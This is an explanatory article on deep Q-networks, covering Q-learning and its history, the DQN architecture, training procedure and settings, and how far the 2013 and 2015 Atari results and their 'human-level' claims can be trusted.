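# Deep Q-networks: what learning from raw experience achieved on Atari games, in simulated control and in operations

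## What does learning from raw experience mean, and why was it hard?

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a program that learns to play video games from the picture on the screen and the score. The artificial intelligence company DeepMind published a first version in 2013, tested on seven Atari 2600 games, and a larger study covering 49 games in 2015. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting, observing what follows and receiving a numerical reward. Supervised learning, the more common approach, needs examples labelled with the right answers, such as board positions paired with an expert's move. A reinforcement learner has no such answers and must work out from the rewards which of its earlier actions contributed to the result.

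Raw experience is experience that nobody has first turned into a convenient form. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their network the video image, the reward, a signal for the end of the game and the list of possible actions. They supplied no rules, no hand-made detectors for balls or enemies, and no access to the console's internal memory. Until then, most successful reinforcement learning on images or speech had relied on people to decide in advance which features of the input mattered.

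### States, rewards and returns

Researchers call the learner the agent and everything it deals with the environment. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. In an Atari game the reward is the change in score since the previous step. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A single screen violates that assumption because a still picture of *Pong* does not show which way the ball is travelling. An agent that learns from screens therefore needs some record of the recent past.

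The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Suppose the next four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 10. With γ = 0.9 the return is 1 + 0 + 0 + 0.9³ × 10 = 8.29. With γ = 0.99, the value in DQN, it is 10.70. Even at 0.99, a point 100 steps away counts for only 0.37, and a point 1,000 steps away for 0.00004. Testers judge Atari agents on the undiscounted score, but Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents tend to score better when they train on the discounted sum, because discounting discourages them from putting off points.

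### Q-values and the Bellman equation

The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. An agent with correct Q-values needs no planning: in each state it takes the action with the highest one. The difficulty is to find them, and the route in is a consistency condition known as the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

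Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, turns this condition into a learning rule. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves the relevant entry part of the way towards the right-hand side of the equation:

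Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Take a corridor with two squares, A and B, and an exit to the right of B that gives 10 points and ends the game. Every entry starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. On the first trip, the agent steps right from A to B and gets no points. B's entries are all 0, so Q(A, right) stays at 0. The agent then steps from B to the exit, and Q(B, right) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. On the second trip, the agent steps right from A again. B's best entry is now 5, so Q(A, right) becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25.

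| After trip | Q(A, right) | Q(B, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Limit | 9 | 10 |

With each trip, the reward influences the estimate for a square one step further back. The entry for A improves even though the step out of A never earns a point, because the agent trains that entry towards a target that contains another of its own estimates. This method, called bootstrapping, lets an agent learn during a game without waiting for the outcome, but it also spreads errors from one estimate to others.

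Q-learning's target uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, whatever the agent actually does there. This makes Q-learning off-policy, meaning it can learn about good play from data that a weaker or more exploratory player produced. The agent still has to explore, because if it always takes the action with the highest current estimate, it may never discover a better one. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. With a finite table and a suitably shrinking learning rate, Q-learning converges to the correct values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

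### Why a table fails for screens

An Atari screen has 160 by 210 pixels in 128 possible colours, so the number of possible pictures has about 70,800 digits. Real games produce only a tiny fraction of these, but even the number of possible states of the console's 128 bytes of memory has 309 digits. No agent could visit all of them even once. A table also stores each screen in a separate row, so what the agent learns about one screen doesn't help it with another that differs by a single pixel.

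Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable weights, θ, and computes Q(s, a; θ) for any state, including states the agent has never seen. In the linear version, a person chooses a list of features, such as "there is something red in this part of the screen", and the estimate is a weighted sum of them. A neural network can learn its own features in its inner layers. In both cases, training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared gap between the estimate and the Bellman target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ). Because the targets also depend on the weights, they shift with every update, whereas in supervised learning they stay fixed.

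A convolutional network is the natural choice for images. Its first layer slides small filters, each a grid of weights a few pixels wide, across the image, and each filter gives a strong output wherever its pattern occurs. Later layers combine these outputs to detect larger patterns. Because the network applies the same filter at every position, it needs far fewer weights than one with separate weights for each pixel, and a filter that detects a ball on the left also detects it on the right.

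### A success in backgammon that did not spread

Two decades before DQN, a neural network had already learned a hard game from experience. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that trained by playing against itself. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) put the number of backgammon positions above 10²⁰. That is too many to store in a table, so the program used a neural network to estimate the likely outcome from each position. After each move, it shifted its earlier estimates towards its latest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. This method is called temporal-difference learning. Q-learning belongs to the same family, but it estimates the value of actions rather than positions.

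Given only the raw positions of the checkers, Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, using a network with 40 hidden units. That matched his earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games with the help of hand-made features. TD-Gammon surpassed Neurogammon only when Tesauro added those features to its input. With them, version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The best-known success of reinforcement learning before 2013 therefore relied partly on human knowledge to reach mastery.

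Attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and checkers did much less well. Tesauro had seen reasons to expect trouble. Dice push a self-taught player into varied positions, whereas in a game without chance it can stay within a narrow range of play. Dice also make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next, and backgammon games end even when both sides move at random. Pollack and Blair, in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, doubted that the learning method had mattered much. They took a network with 3,980 weights, added random noise to make a challenger, played the two against each other, and moved the champion 5% of the way towards any challenger that won. After 100,000 rounds of this, the network won at least 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a strong public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. They credited self-play and the dynamics of backgammon.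 Their result shows that a crude method can reach respectable play in this game, but it is little evidence about how to reach master level, which they acknowledged their networks did not attempt.

Plaat (2020) recalls in the textbook *Learning to Play* that games specialists widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and that many student theses had confirmed this view.

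### Learning rules that diverge

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Boyan and Moore replaced the table of value estimates with an approximator in several toy problems, including moving a point to one corner of a square and rocking an underpowered car up a hill. Quadratic regression, a small neural network and a method that fits nearby points each diverged on at least one problem, as small fitting errors grew from one round to the next and the estimates never settled. Sutton (1995), in a paper also titled *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reported good results on all the same control tasks using features that each respond to a small patch of states. Reinforcement learning with an approximator could therefore work, depending on the choice of approximator.

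In *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy studied the simpler task of predicting a process's long-term cost when there are no actions to choose. They proved that temporal-difference learning converges with probability 1 if the approximator is linear and the updates follow the states in the order the process visits them. The accuracy guarantee is loose, though. For the one-step version with a discount factor of 0.99, their bound permits an error 100 times that of the best fit the features allow. They also showed that learning can diverge when either condition is dropped. They built a nonlinear approximator whose estimates diverge, and proved that if the training states come from any distribution other than the natural one, some linear case diverges as well. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, had published a similar counterexample.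 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their nonlinear example somewhat contrived and left open whether an ordinary neural network could diverge in this way. Still, their guarantee does not cover Q-learning with a neural network, which is both nonlinear and off-policy, and most reinforcement learning research moved to linear methods.

A few researchers kept using neural networks. Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, explained that changing a network's weights to correct the value of one state also changes the values of distant states, often for the worse, so learning after every step could take tens of thousands of episodes. His method, NFQ, kept every transition the agent had experienced. It repeatedly computed a target for each transition and refitted the network to the whole collection. In simulation, NFQ learned to balance a pole in all 50 repetitions from 200 episodes of random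 pushes, about two minutes of simulated time. With 50 episodes, it succeeded in 23 of the 50 repetitions. Riedmiller, Montemerlo and Dahlkamp (2007), in *Learning to drive a real car in 20 minutes*, used NFQ to learn to steer a real robot car from data collected on the car itself.

NFQ did not learn from raw input, though. Its pole controller received two numbers, angle and angular velocity. Lange and Riedmiller's Deep Fitted Q of 2010 did learn to control a race car from pixels, according to the project page *data efficient rl*. Mnih and colleagues describe this line of work as first training a separate network to compress the image into a few numbers, then applying NFQ to those. The compression network was trained without information about which details mattered for control. Refitting to the full collection also takes more computation each round as experience accumulates, which is a problem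 for an agent that must process millions of screens.

### A test bed of many games

To measure progress towards general methods, researchers needed tasks that nobody had designed with a particular method in mind. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) met that need with *The Arcade Learning Environment* (ALE), which wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, in a common interface. ALE delivers 60 frames per second of game time, accepts 18 joystick actions, and reports the score and when the game ends. It can run at up to 6,000 frames per second, so an agent can gather experience up to a hundred times faster than a person could.

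Bellemare and colleagues argued for testing on many games because the games are varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to resemble real problems, and made by independent designers with no stake in any algorithm. When researchers adjust a method until it excels at one task, its score mostly reflects the effort they put into adjusting it. Bellemare and colleagues therefore tuned their agents on five games and tested them on fifty others. One of their methods, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the tuning games but very poorly on the rest, a weakness that the tuning games alone would not have revealed. Later work followed the split inconsistently, and Machado and colleagues warn that with about 60 games in the standard suite, a whole field can overfit to the benchmark.

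The agents in that first study show where the field stood just before DQN. They used SARSA(λ), an on-policy relative of Q-learning, with linear approximation on hand-designed features. The simplest feature set divided the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and recorded which of the 128 colours appeared in each, giving 28,672 yes-or-no features. Learning beat trivial strategies, such as random play or holding down one button, in 40 of 55 games, but the scores were still low. On *Asterix* the best learner averaged 987 points, compared with 620 for a human beginner and 290,700 for a search program that used the emulator to look ahead. A learner could not count on having a perfect copy of the game or about 15 seconds for each move, as the search program did, but the program's result showed that much higher scores were possible.

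### Three difficulties

Deep convolutional networks had meanwhile transformed image recognition, and using one in place of the hand-designed features was an obvious idea. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons why reinforcement learning does not suit such networks. One is that image classifiers had learned from large collections of labelled pictures, whereas a game supplies only a reward, a single number that is often zero, noisy and delayed. An action can come thousands of steps before the points it earns.

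Another difficulty is that the training examples are correlated. Standard training methods assume that examples are independent, like pictures drawn at random from a large collection. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order sees much the same example repeatedly, and each update adjusts the weights to suit whatever is on the screen at that moment.

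The last difficulty is that the data change as the agent learns, while deep learning methods usually assume a fixed source of examples. If the current estimates favour moving left, the agent spends its time on the left of the screen and trains mostly on what happens there. A small change in the weights can then make moving right look better, and the training data come mostly from the right instead. This loop can trap the agent in poor play or make the estimates diverge. To address the second and third difficulties, Mnih and colleagues used experience replay, which stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them. Long-Ji Lin had combined replay with small neural networks some twenty years earlier. Replay does not shorten the delay between an action and its reward.

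## How does a deep Q-network learn to play a game?

A DQN agent learns while it plays. It chooses a joystick action fifteen times per second of game time, and after every fourth choice it adjusts its network using 32 stored moments of play. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues published the standard version of the algorithm in 2015, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. DeepMind also released *DQN 3.0*, a program for reproducing the paper's experiments, and its code clarifies several points that the paper leaves vague.

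### From the screen to the network's input

The emulator produces 60 frames per second, but the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action on the frames in between. This is called frame skipping, and each decision, together with the four frames it covers, is called an agent step. The emulator needs much less computation than the network, so frame skipping lets the agent play about four times as many games in nearly the same computing time.

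The Atari 2600 could display only a few moving objects at once, so some games drew certain objects on even frames and others on odd frames. A program that looked at one frame in four would get only even or only odd frames and might never receive a picture of half the enemies. DQN therefore gives each pixel the larger of its values in the current and previous frames. It then keeps only the luminance, or brightness, and shrinks the picture from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84.

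The last step is frame stacking, which joins the four most recent processed frames into one input. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), who rebuilt the algorithm, explain in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that these are the last four frames the agent received, which are four emulator frames apart. The oldest and newest frames in a stack are therefore 12 emulator frames apart, or a fifth of a second. In *Pong* that is enough to show the ball's direction and speed. Mnih and colleagues report that the algorithm also works with stacks of three or five frames, but no such stack can help when the right move depends on something that happened a minute earlier.

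### The network

The input is a block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. It passes through three convolutional layers, then a layer of 512 units that combines all of the third layer's outputs, and finally an output layer that produces the Q-values. Each filter in the first layer covers 8 × 8 pixels in all four frames, so it can respond to movement as well as shape. It moves four pixels at a time, giving 20 × 20 positions. After every layer except the last, a rectifier replaces negative numbers with zero. Without that step, each Q-value could only be a weighted sum of the pixels.

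| Layer | Filters or units | Output size | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 32 filters, 8 × 8, shift of 4 | 20 × 20 × 32 | 8,224 |
| Convolution 2 | 64 filters, 4 × 4, shift of 2 | 9 × 9 × 64 | 32,832 |
| Convolution 3 | 64 filters, 3 × 3, shift of 1 | 7 × 7 × 64 | 36,928 |
| Fully connected | 512 units | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Output | 18 units (for 18 actions) | 18 | 9,234 |
| Total | | | 1,693,362 |

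These counts include one constant, called a bias, for each filter or unit. Each first-layer filter has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights and a bias, so the layer's 32 filters have 8,224 in total. The fully connected layer accounts for 95% of the network's total because each of its 512 units has a separate weight for each of its 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 inputs. The convolutional layers, which do most of the visual processing, have fewer than 80,000 weights. Each position in the third layer's output depends on a patch of 36 × 36 pixels, nearly a fifth of the 84 × 84 input.

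The output layer gives one Q-value for each action that is valid in the game, between 4 and 18 in total. Some earlier designs, including NFQ, took the state and one action together as input and returned a single Q-value. With 18 actions, such a network has to run 18 times before the agent can compare them, whereas DQN gets all 18 values from one run. This difference matters even more in training, where the algorithm needs the best next value for each of 32 transitions, which takes 32 evaluations instead of 576. Each extra action adds only 513 weights to DQN.

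### One decision

Suppose a game has four valid actions and the network's outputs for the current stack are 9.2, 9.5, 8.9 and 9.0. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks one of the four at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the second action, which has the highest estimate. At the start ε is 1, so the agent plays entirely at random. After 50,000 agent steps, ε falls linearly to 0.1 over the next million steps and stays there for the rest of training. From then on, the agent takes the second action in this example 92.5% of the time, 90% because of its estimate and 2.5% by chance.

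The emulator holds the chosen action for four frames. The program then clips the reward, changing any gain in score to 1 and any loss to −1, and leaving zero as it is. Scores differ enormously between games, and clipping lets a single learning rate work for all of them. With γ = 0.99, it also keeps every true Q-value between −100 and 100, since an endless run of rewards of 1 is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. However, clipping prevents the agent from telling a large gain from a small one. It applies only in training, and testing uses the real score.

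The program now stores the stack, the action, the clipped reward and the next stack in the replay memory as one transition, with a marker if the episode ended. In games with a life counter, losing a life counts as the end of an episode during training, although the game continues.

### One training update

To train, the program draws 32 transitions at random from the replay memory and adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

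L(θ) = average of ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

The first part of the bracket, r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), is the target. It has the same form as the target in tabular Q-learning, but its Q-values come from a second network with weights θ⁻, called the target network, which is an older copy of the current one. If the transition ended an episode, there is no next state to value and the target is just r. The program treats the target as a fixed number. It computes how a small change in each weight of the current network would alter Q(s, a; θ), then changes θ in the direction that brings this estimate closer to the target, leaving θ⁻ unchanged.

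Suppose a transition has a reward of 1 and the target network's highest output for the next stack of frames is 10. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the current network's estimate for the action the agent took is 9.5, the error is 10.9 − 9.5 = 1.4, which DQN clips to 1 before it computes the change in the weights. If the agent had lost a life on that step, the target would have been 1 and the error 1 − 9.5 = −8.5, which DQN would have clipped to −1.

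If the estimates were stored in a table, an error of 1.4 with a learning rate of 0.5 would raise this one from 9.5 to exactly 10.2. In the network, the update raises the estimate by an amount that is not set directly, and it also changes the estimates for other screens.

Mnih and colleagues write in the 2015 paper that they clip the error term to between −1 and 1. In the released code, the clipping applies to the difference between target and estimate, so an error larger than 1 in size affects the weights only as much as an error of 1. Roderick and colleagues explain that this prevents a single minibatch from changing the weights drastically. The paper's wording could also be read as clipping the squared error, but then large errors would have no effect on the weights, because a constant loss gives no direction for changing them. Clipping the difference is the same as using the Huber loss,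 which equals half the squared error for errors up to 1 in size and the absolute error minus one half beyond that. For an error of 1.4, it gives 0.9, against 0.98 for half the square. Keras' *Deep Q-Learning for Atari Breakout*, a tutorial for a widely used neural network library, applies the Huber loss directly.

Clipping the error also changes what the network learns. The Bellman equation calls for an expected value over all possible next states, while a stored transition records only the one that occurred. Squared error still gives the right estimate on average. If the same state and action lead to a target of 9.8 half the time and 10.4 the other half, the average loss is lowest at 10.1, their mean. The randomness adds the variance of the targets to the loss, but that amount does not depend on θ, so it has no effect on the update. With clipping, rare, large outcomes have too little effect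 on the estimate. If the target is 10 nine times out of ten and 20 the tenth time, the mean is 11, but the Huber loss is lowest at about 10.1, because the large error moves the estimate no more than an error of 1 would.

Once the program has the clipped errors, an optimiser sets how far each weight moves. DQN uses a variant of RMSProp, which divides each weight's change by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with a weight. The usual version of RMSProp divides by the square root of the average squared gradient. The code of *DQN 3.0* first subtracts the square of the average gradient, which makes the divisor an estimate of the gradient's standard deviation, and adds 0.01 under the root so that the divisor never falls below 0.1. When Roderick and colleagues used the usual version, they had to cut the learning rate from 0.00025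 to 0.00005.

### The full loop

The paper sets out the whole procedure as Algorithm 1. With the details from the released code, it runs as follows.

1. Create an empty replay memory, a network with random weights and a target network with the same weights.
2. Play at random for a while without training, so that the first updates do not depend on a handful of similar screens.
3. Choose an action with the ε-greedy rule, hold it for four emulator frames, and store the transition. When the memory is full, overwrite the oldest one.
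4. After every fourth agent step, draw a minibatch of transitions and make one update.
5. At regular intervals, copy the current weights into the target network.
6. Go back to step 3. When an episode ends, start the next one; a new game begins with up to 30 emulator actions that do nothing, so that games start from slightly different positions.

The printed Algorithm 1 updates the network after every agent step, but the code updates it after every four. Roderick and colleagues note that updating less often makes training much faster, since an update takes far more computation than choosing an action, and that it keeps the contents of the memory closer to the agent's current way of playing.

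The settings below are those of the released code, converted to game time at 15 agent steps per second.

| Setting | Value | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| Random play before the first update | 50,000 agent steps | 56 minutes |
| Replay memory | 1,000,000 transitions | 18.5 hours |
| Minibatch | 32 transitions | |
| Interval between updates | 4 agent steps | 0.27 seconds |
| Interval between copies to the target network | 10,000 agent steps | 11 minutes |
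| Fall of ε from 1 to 0.1 | 1,000,000 agent steps | 18.5 hours |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | |
| Learning rate | 0.00025 | |
| Length of training | 50,000,000 agent steps | 38.6 days |

The agent makes about 12.5 million updates over a full run. Each transition stays in memory for a million agent steps. In that time the agent makes 250,000 updates and draws 8 million samples, so it trains on each transition about eight times, whereas plain Q-learning would use it once.

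Mnih and colleagues chose these values through an informal search on five games: *Pong*, *Breakout*, *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Beam Rider*, because a systematic search would have taken too much computation. They then kept the values fixed for all 49 games, training a new network from scratch on each. Better values exist for some settings. Google's baseline results for its own version of DQN showed that the agent does much better if ε falls to 0.01 in training instead of 0.1. At 0.1, an agent that makes 15 decisions a second acts at random about one and a half times every second, which is a serious handicap in a game where one wrong move loses a life.

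### Which frames, and which steps?

These numbers are hard to compare with those in other papers because "frame" can mean different things. Mnih and colleagues report training for 50 million frames, or around 38 days of game experience. At 60 frames per second, 50 million emulator frames last only 9.6 days, so their "frames" must be agent steps, and the emulator produced 200 million frames. *Go-Explore* (2019), a paper on a later Atari method, distinguishes "game frames" from "training frames", and there are usually four game frames to each training frame.

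The copying interval is also ambiguous. Mnih and colleagues write in one passage that they copy the weights every C updates, but in Algorithm 1 they copy them every C steps. The two readings differ by a factor of four. With C = 10,000, the code copies the weights every 10,000 agent steps, or every 2,500 updates. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for building such agents, also lists the 2015 interval as 10,000 agent steps, whereas *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) uses 10,000 parameter updates for its tuned version of double DQN, a later variant.

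The factor of four matters because the copying interval fixes how long the network trains towards one set of targets. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) treats an interval of K updates as K successive gradient steps on the same problem. Seen this way, DQN resembles NFQ, except that NFQ trains a network from scratch in every round, while DQN takes 2,500 small steps on random samples, refreshes the targets and continues with the same weights.

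### Fitting a million transitions in memory

A preprocessed frame takes 7,056 bytes at one byte per pixel. Each transition contains two stacks of four frames, or 56,448 bytes, so storing a million transitions in full would take about 56 GB. Most of that would be duplicate data, because the two stacks in a transition share three frames and neighbouring transitions also overlap.

The released code stores each frame only once, which reduces the total to about 7 GB. When it draws a transition, it rebuilds both stacks from five consecutive frames and blanks out any frame from a previous episode. It stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255 and converts it to a fraction only when the network needs it. Storing the fractions as 32-bit numbers would take 28 GB for the same million frames. The replay memory is still a burden on small machines, so the Keras tutorial cuts it to 100,000 transitions.

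### What a reproduction showed

Roderick and colleagues trained their version for the full 50 million agent steps on three games. It averaged 19.7 on *Pong*, 339 on *Breakout* and 6,309 on *Seaquest*, compared with 18.9, 401 and 5,286 in the 2015 paper. They attributed the differences to the optimiser and learning rate. A run took about three days, compared with ten and a half for DeepMind's code on the same machine. Three games are a small sample, but the results are close enough to suggest that the published algorithm and the released code together are sufficient to reproduce the method.

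Treating the loss of a life as the end of an episode turned out to be far more important than its brief mention in the paper suggests. Without this rule, the agent learned *Breakout* more slowly. It caught up about halfway through training, though its scores varied more. On *Seaquest* it remained clearly worse throughout. In most games rewards are never negative, so an agent that loses a life and plays on receives no immediate penalty. If losing a life ends the episode, the target drops to the reward alone, as in the example above where it fell from 10.9 to 1, and the agent quickly learns to avoid the moves that led there.

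Roderick and colleagues also warn that scores do not rise steadily. An agent could average more than 400 points on *Breakout* and then only about 200 after more training. This is partly because DQN improves its value estimates, and better estimates do not always produce better play. In their example, the true values of two actions are 2 and 3, and the network estimates them as 0 and 1. Both estimates are wrong by 2, but the agent still picks the better action. After more training, the estimates become 2 and 1. The first is now exact and the second is unchanged, yet the agent picks the wrong action. One move rarely matters much by itself, so the available actions often have similar values, and small errors are enough to change the choice. To deal with this, the released code tests the agent every 250,000 agent steps and keeps a copy of the network with the best score so far.

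### From the 2013 version to the 2015 version

Much of the method was already in place in 2013, when Mnih and colleagues used a replay memory of the same size, minibatches of 32, clipped rewards and the same fall in ε. Their network was smaller, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a layer of 256 units, or about 680,000 weights for a game with 18 actions. They shrank the screen to 110 × 84 pixels and cut out a square that roughly covered the playing area, because their convolution software accepted only square inputs. The 2015 version rescaled the entire screen instead, so it kept the edges. It also trained for 50 million frames by the researchers' count, up from 10 million.

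The main change to the algorithm itself in the 2015 version was the separate target network. In the 2013 paper's equations, the previous weights stay fixed while the network trains, but the pseudocode computes each target with the current weights. Every update therefore changed the targets as well as the estimates. Successive screens look alike, so an update that raises Q(s, a) often raises the values of the next state too, and with them the target for Q(s, a). The estimate and the target can keep raising each other until the estimates oscillate or diverge. In the 2015 version, a change in the weights doesn't affect the targets until the algorithm next copies the weights to the target network, up to 10,000 agent steps later.

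## What did the 2013 and 2015 Atari experiments find, and how far can such scores be trusted?

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on seven Atari games for 10 million frames each, by their own count. They used the same network design and settings for every game, except that the agent chose an action on every third frame in *Space Invaders* and every fourth frame in the others. The lasers in *Space Invaders* blink, and the agent couldn't see them when it received only every fourth frame.

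*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) compared DQN's average score with those of a random player, a human expert and two earlier linear learners that used hand-designed features. One of the linear learners also learned which parts of the screen the player controls. The expert's score was the median after about two hours with each game. DQN beat both linear learners on all seven games and the expert on *Breakout*, *Enduro* and *Pong*.

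The paper still counts only six wins over earlier methods, because HyperNEAT had scored higher on *Space Invaders*. HyperNEAT, which evolves networks instead of training them, had reached 1,720 points with the help of a hand-made object detector, while DQN's best single game reached 1,075. HyperNEAT's score depended on a fixed series of moves that worked because the game always unfolded in the same way.

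### The human-normalised score

Raw scores are no use for comparing games, since 168 points is an excellent result in *Breakout* and a terrible one in *Seaquest*. The 2015 paper therefore rescales each score so that random play is 0% and the human reference player is 100%:

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In the 2013 results for *Breakout*, the random player averaged 1.2 points, the expert scored 31 and DQN averaged 168. DQN's human-normalised score is therefore (168 − 1.2) / (31 − 1.2), or 560%. The last column of the table below gives this score for all seven games.

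| Game | Random | Better linear learner | DQN | Human expert | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| *Pong* | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| *Enduro* | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| *Beam Rider* | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| *Space Invaders* | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| *Q\*bert* | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| *Seaquest* | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

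Mnih and colleagues described performance on *Beam Rider* as close to human, a generous description of a 53% score. They thought the last three games were harder because those games require a long-term strategy.

A summary of these results also depends heavily on how it combines the games. The mean of the table's seven percentages is 143%, which suggests an agent well above the expert, but the median is 53%. *Breakout* alone contributes 80 percentage points to the mean. The expert beats random play in that game by only 30 game points, so each extra point the agent scores raises its *Breakout* result by more than 3 percentage points.

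### Forty-nine games in 2015

The 2015 study covered the 49 games for which the earlier methods had published scores. Mnih and colleagues again trained a separate network for each game, then tested each agent on 30 episodes of up to five minutes. Each episode began with a random number of idle actions, and the agent still took a random action 5% of the time.

The human scores came from a professional games tester, who used the same emulator at normal speed with the sound off and could not pause, save or reload. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and the scores were averaged. The random player changed its action ten times a second, about as fast as a person can press the fire button. When Mnih and colleagues let the random player act on every frame instead, DQN's normalised score changed by more than 5% in only six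 games, and DQN was far ahead of the tester in all six.

DQN scored higher than the best earlier learning method on 43 of the 49 games, and reached more than 75% on the human-normalised scale on 29. Four of those 29 were among the five games used to choose the settings. The other 25 were among the 44 games not used for that purpose, so the settings also worked well on many games they were not chosen on. The 29 include shooting games, *Boxing* and the driving game *Enduro*. The paper lists *River Raid* among the games in which DQN excels, although its chart places that game below the 75% line.

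*Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a labyrinth, came last, with a score of about zero. A player may need thousands of actions to earn the first points. Machado and colleagues found that DQN occasionally stumbled on a reward during training but did not learn to obtain it consistently. Later agents made progress only with methods designed for exploration.

In *Breakout*, the agent found a strategy that many people take a while to discover. It knocked a tunnel through one side of the brick wall, so that the ball went behind the wall and destroyed many bricks from above. The network's estimate of the state's value, in clipped rewards, rose from about 17 while the agent cleared the lowest bricks to about 21 just before the ball broke through, and passed 23 afterwards. In *Pong*, with the ball approaching and the paddle out of position, the estimate for "up" stayed high while the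 estimate for "down", which would have missed the ball, fell from about 0.7 to −0.9.

In DeepMind's announcement, *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called such strategies surprisingly far-sighted. But the agent looks only a short way ahead, because discounting cuts the value of a reward seven seconds away to about a third. The tunnel brings points soon enough for the agent to learn to dig it, and breaking the bricks on the way also earns points.

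Mnih and colleagues also tested whether the deep network mattered. They replaced it with a single linear layer, kept experience replay and the target network, and trained on five games for 10 million frames at three learning rates. The linear version did worse. This test isolates the effect of the network better than the comparison with earlier learners, which differed from DQN in features, learning rule and amount of training.

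### What "human-level" meant

The 2015 paper defines human-level control, the phrase in its title, as a human-normalised score of 75% or more. An agent reaches 75% when its score is three-quarters of the way from random play's score to the human tester's, which can differ from 75% of the tester's score. In the 2013 figures for *Pong*, random play averages −20.4 and the expert −3, so the threshold would be −7.4, and an agent could meet it while losing by an average of seven points.

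Kumaran and Hassabis wrote of "a professional human player", but the person's profession was testing games, and two hours of practice is little time to master a game. The five-minute limit also matters in games where a good player can continue for much longer. DQN therefore came close to or surpassed one skilled newcomer on 29 of 49 games, and it had far more practice than the tester did.

The "human-level" label also hides how widely DQN's results varied between games. DQN scored many times as much as the tester on *Video Pinball*, *Boxing* and *Breakout*, where fast reactions and precise timing help. It did little better than random play on *Private Eye* and *Gravitar*, which need exploration or planning over longer periods.

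### Could the agents have memorised the games?

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and in the emulator the same actions from the same start lead to the same result. A program can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of moves without using the screen. Machado and colleagues built one, called the Brute, which keeps a tree of every sequence it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally tries a random variation. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

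To expose programs that rely on memorised action sequences, Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the ALE. On each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of using the one the agent has just chosen. A new action therefore misses the first frame a quarter of the time, and all four frames of an agent step only once in 256 times. Even these short delays are enough to disrupt a memorised sequence. Machado and colleagues then trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million emulator frames with and without sticky actions, and averaged their scores over the last 100 training episodes.

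| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

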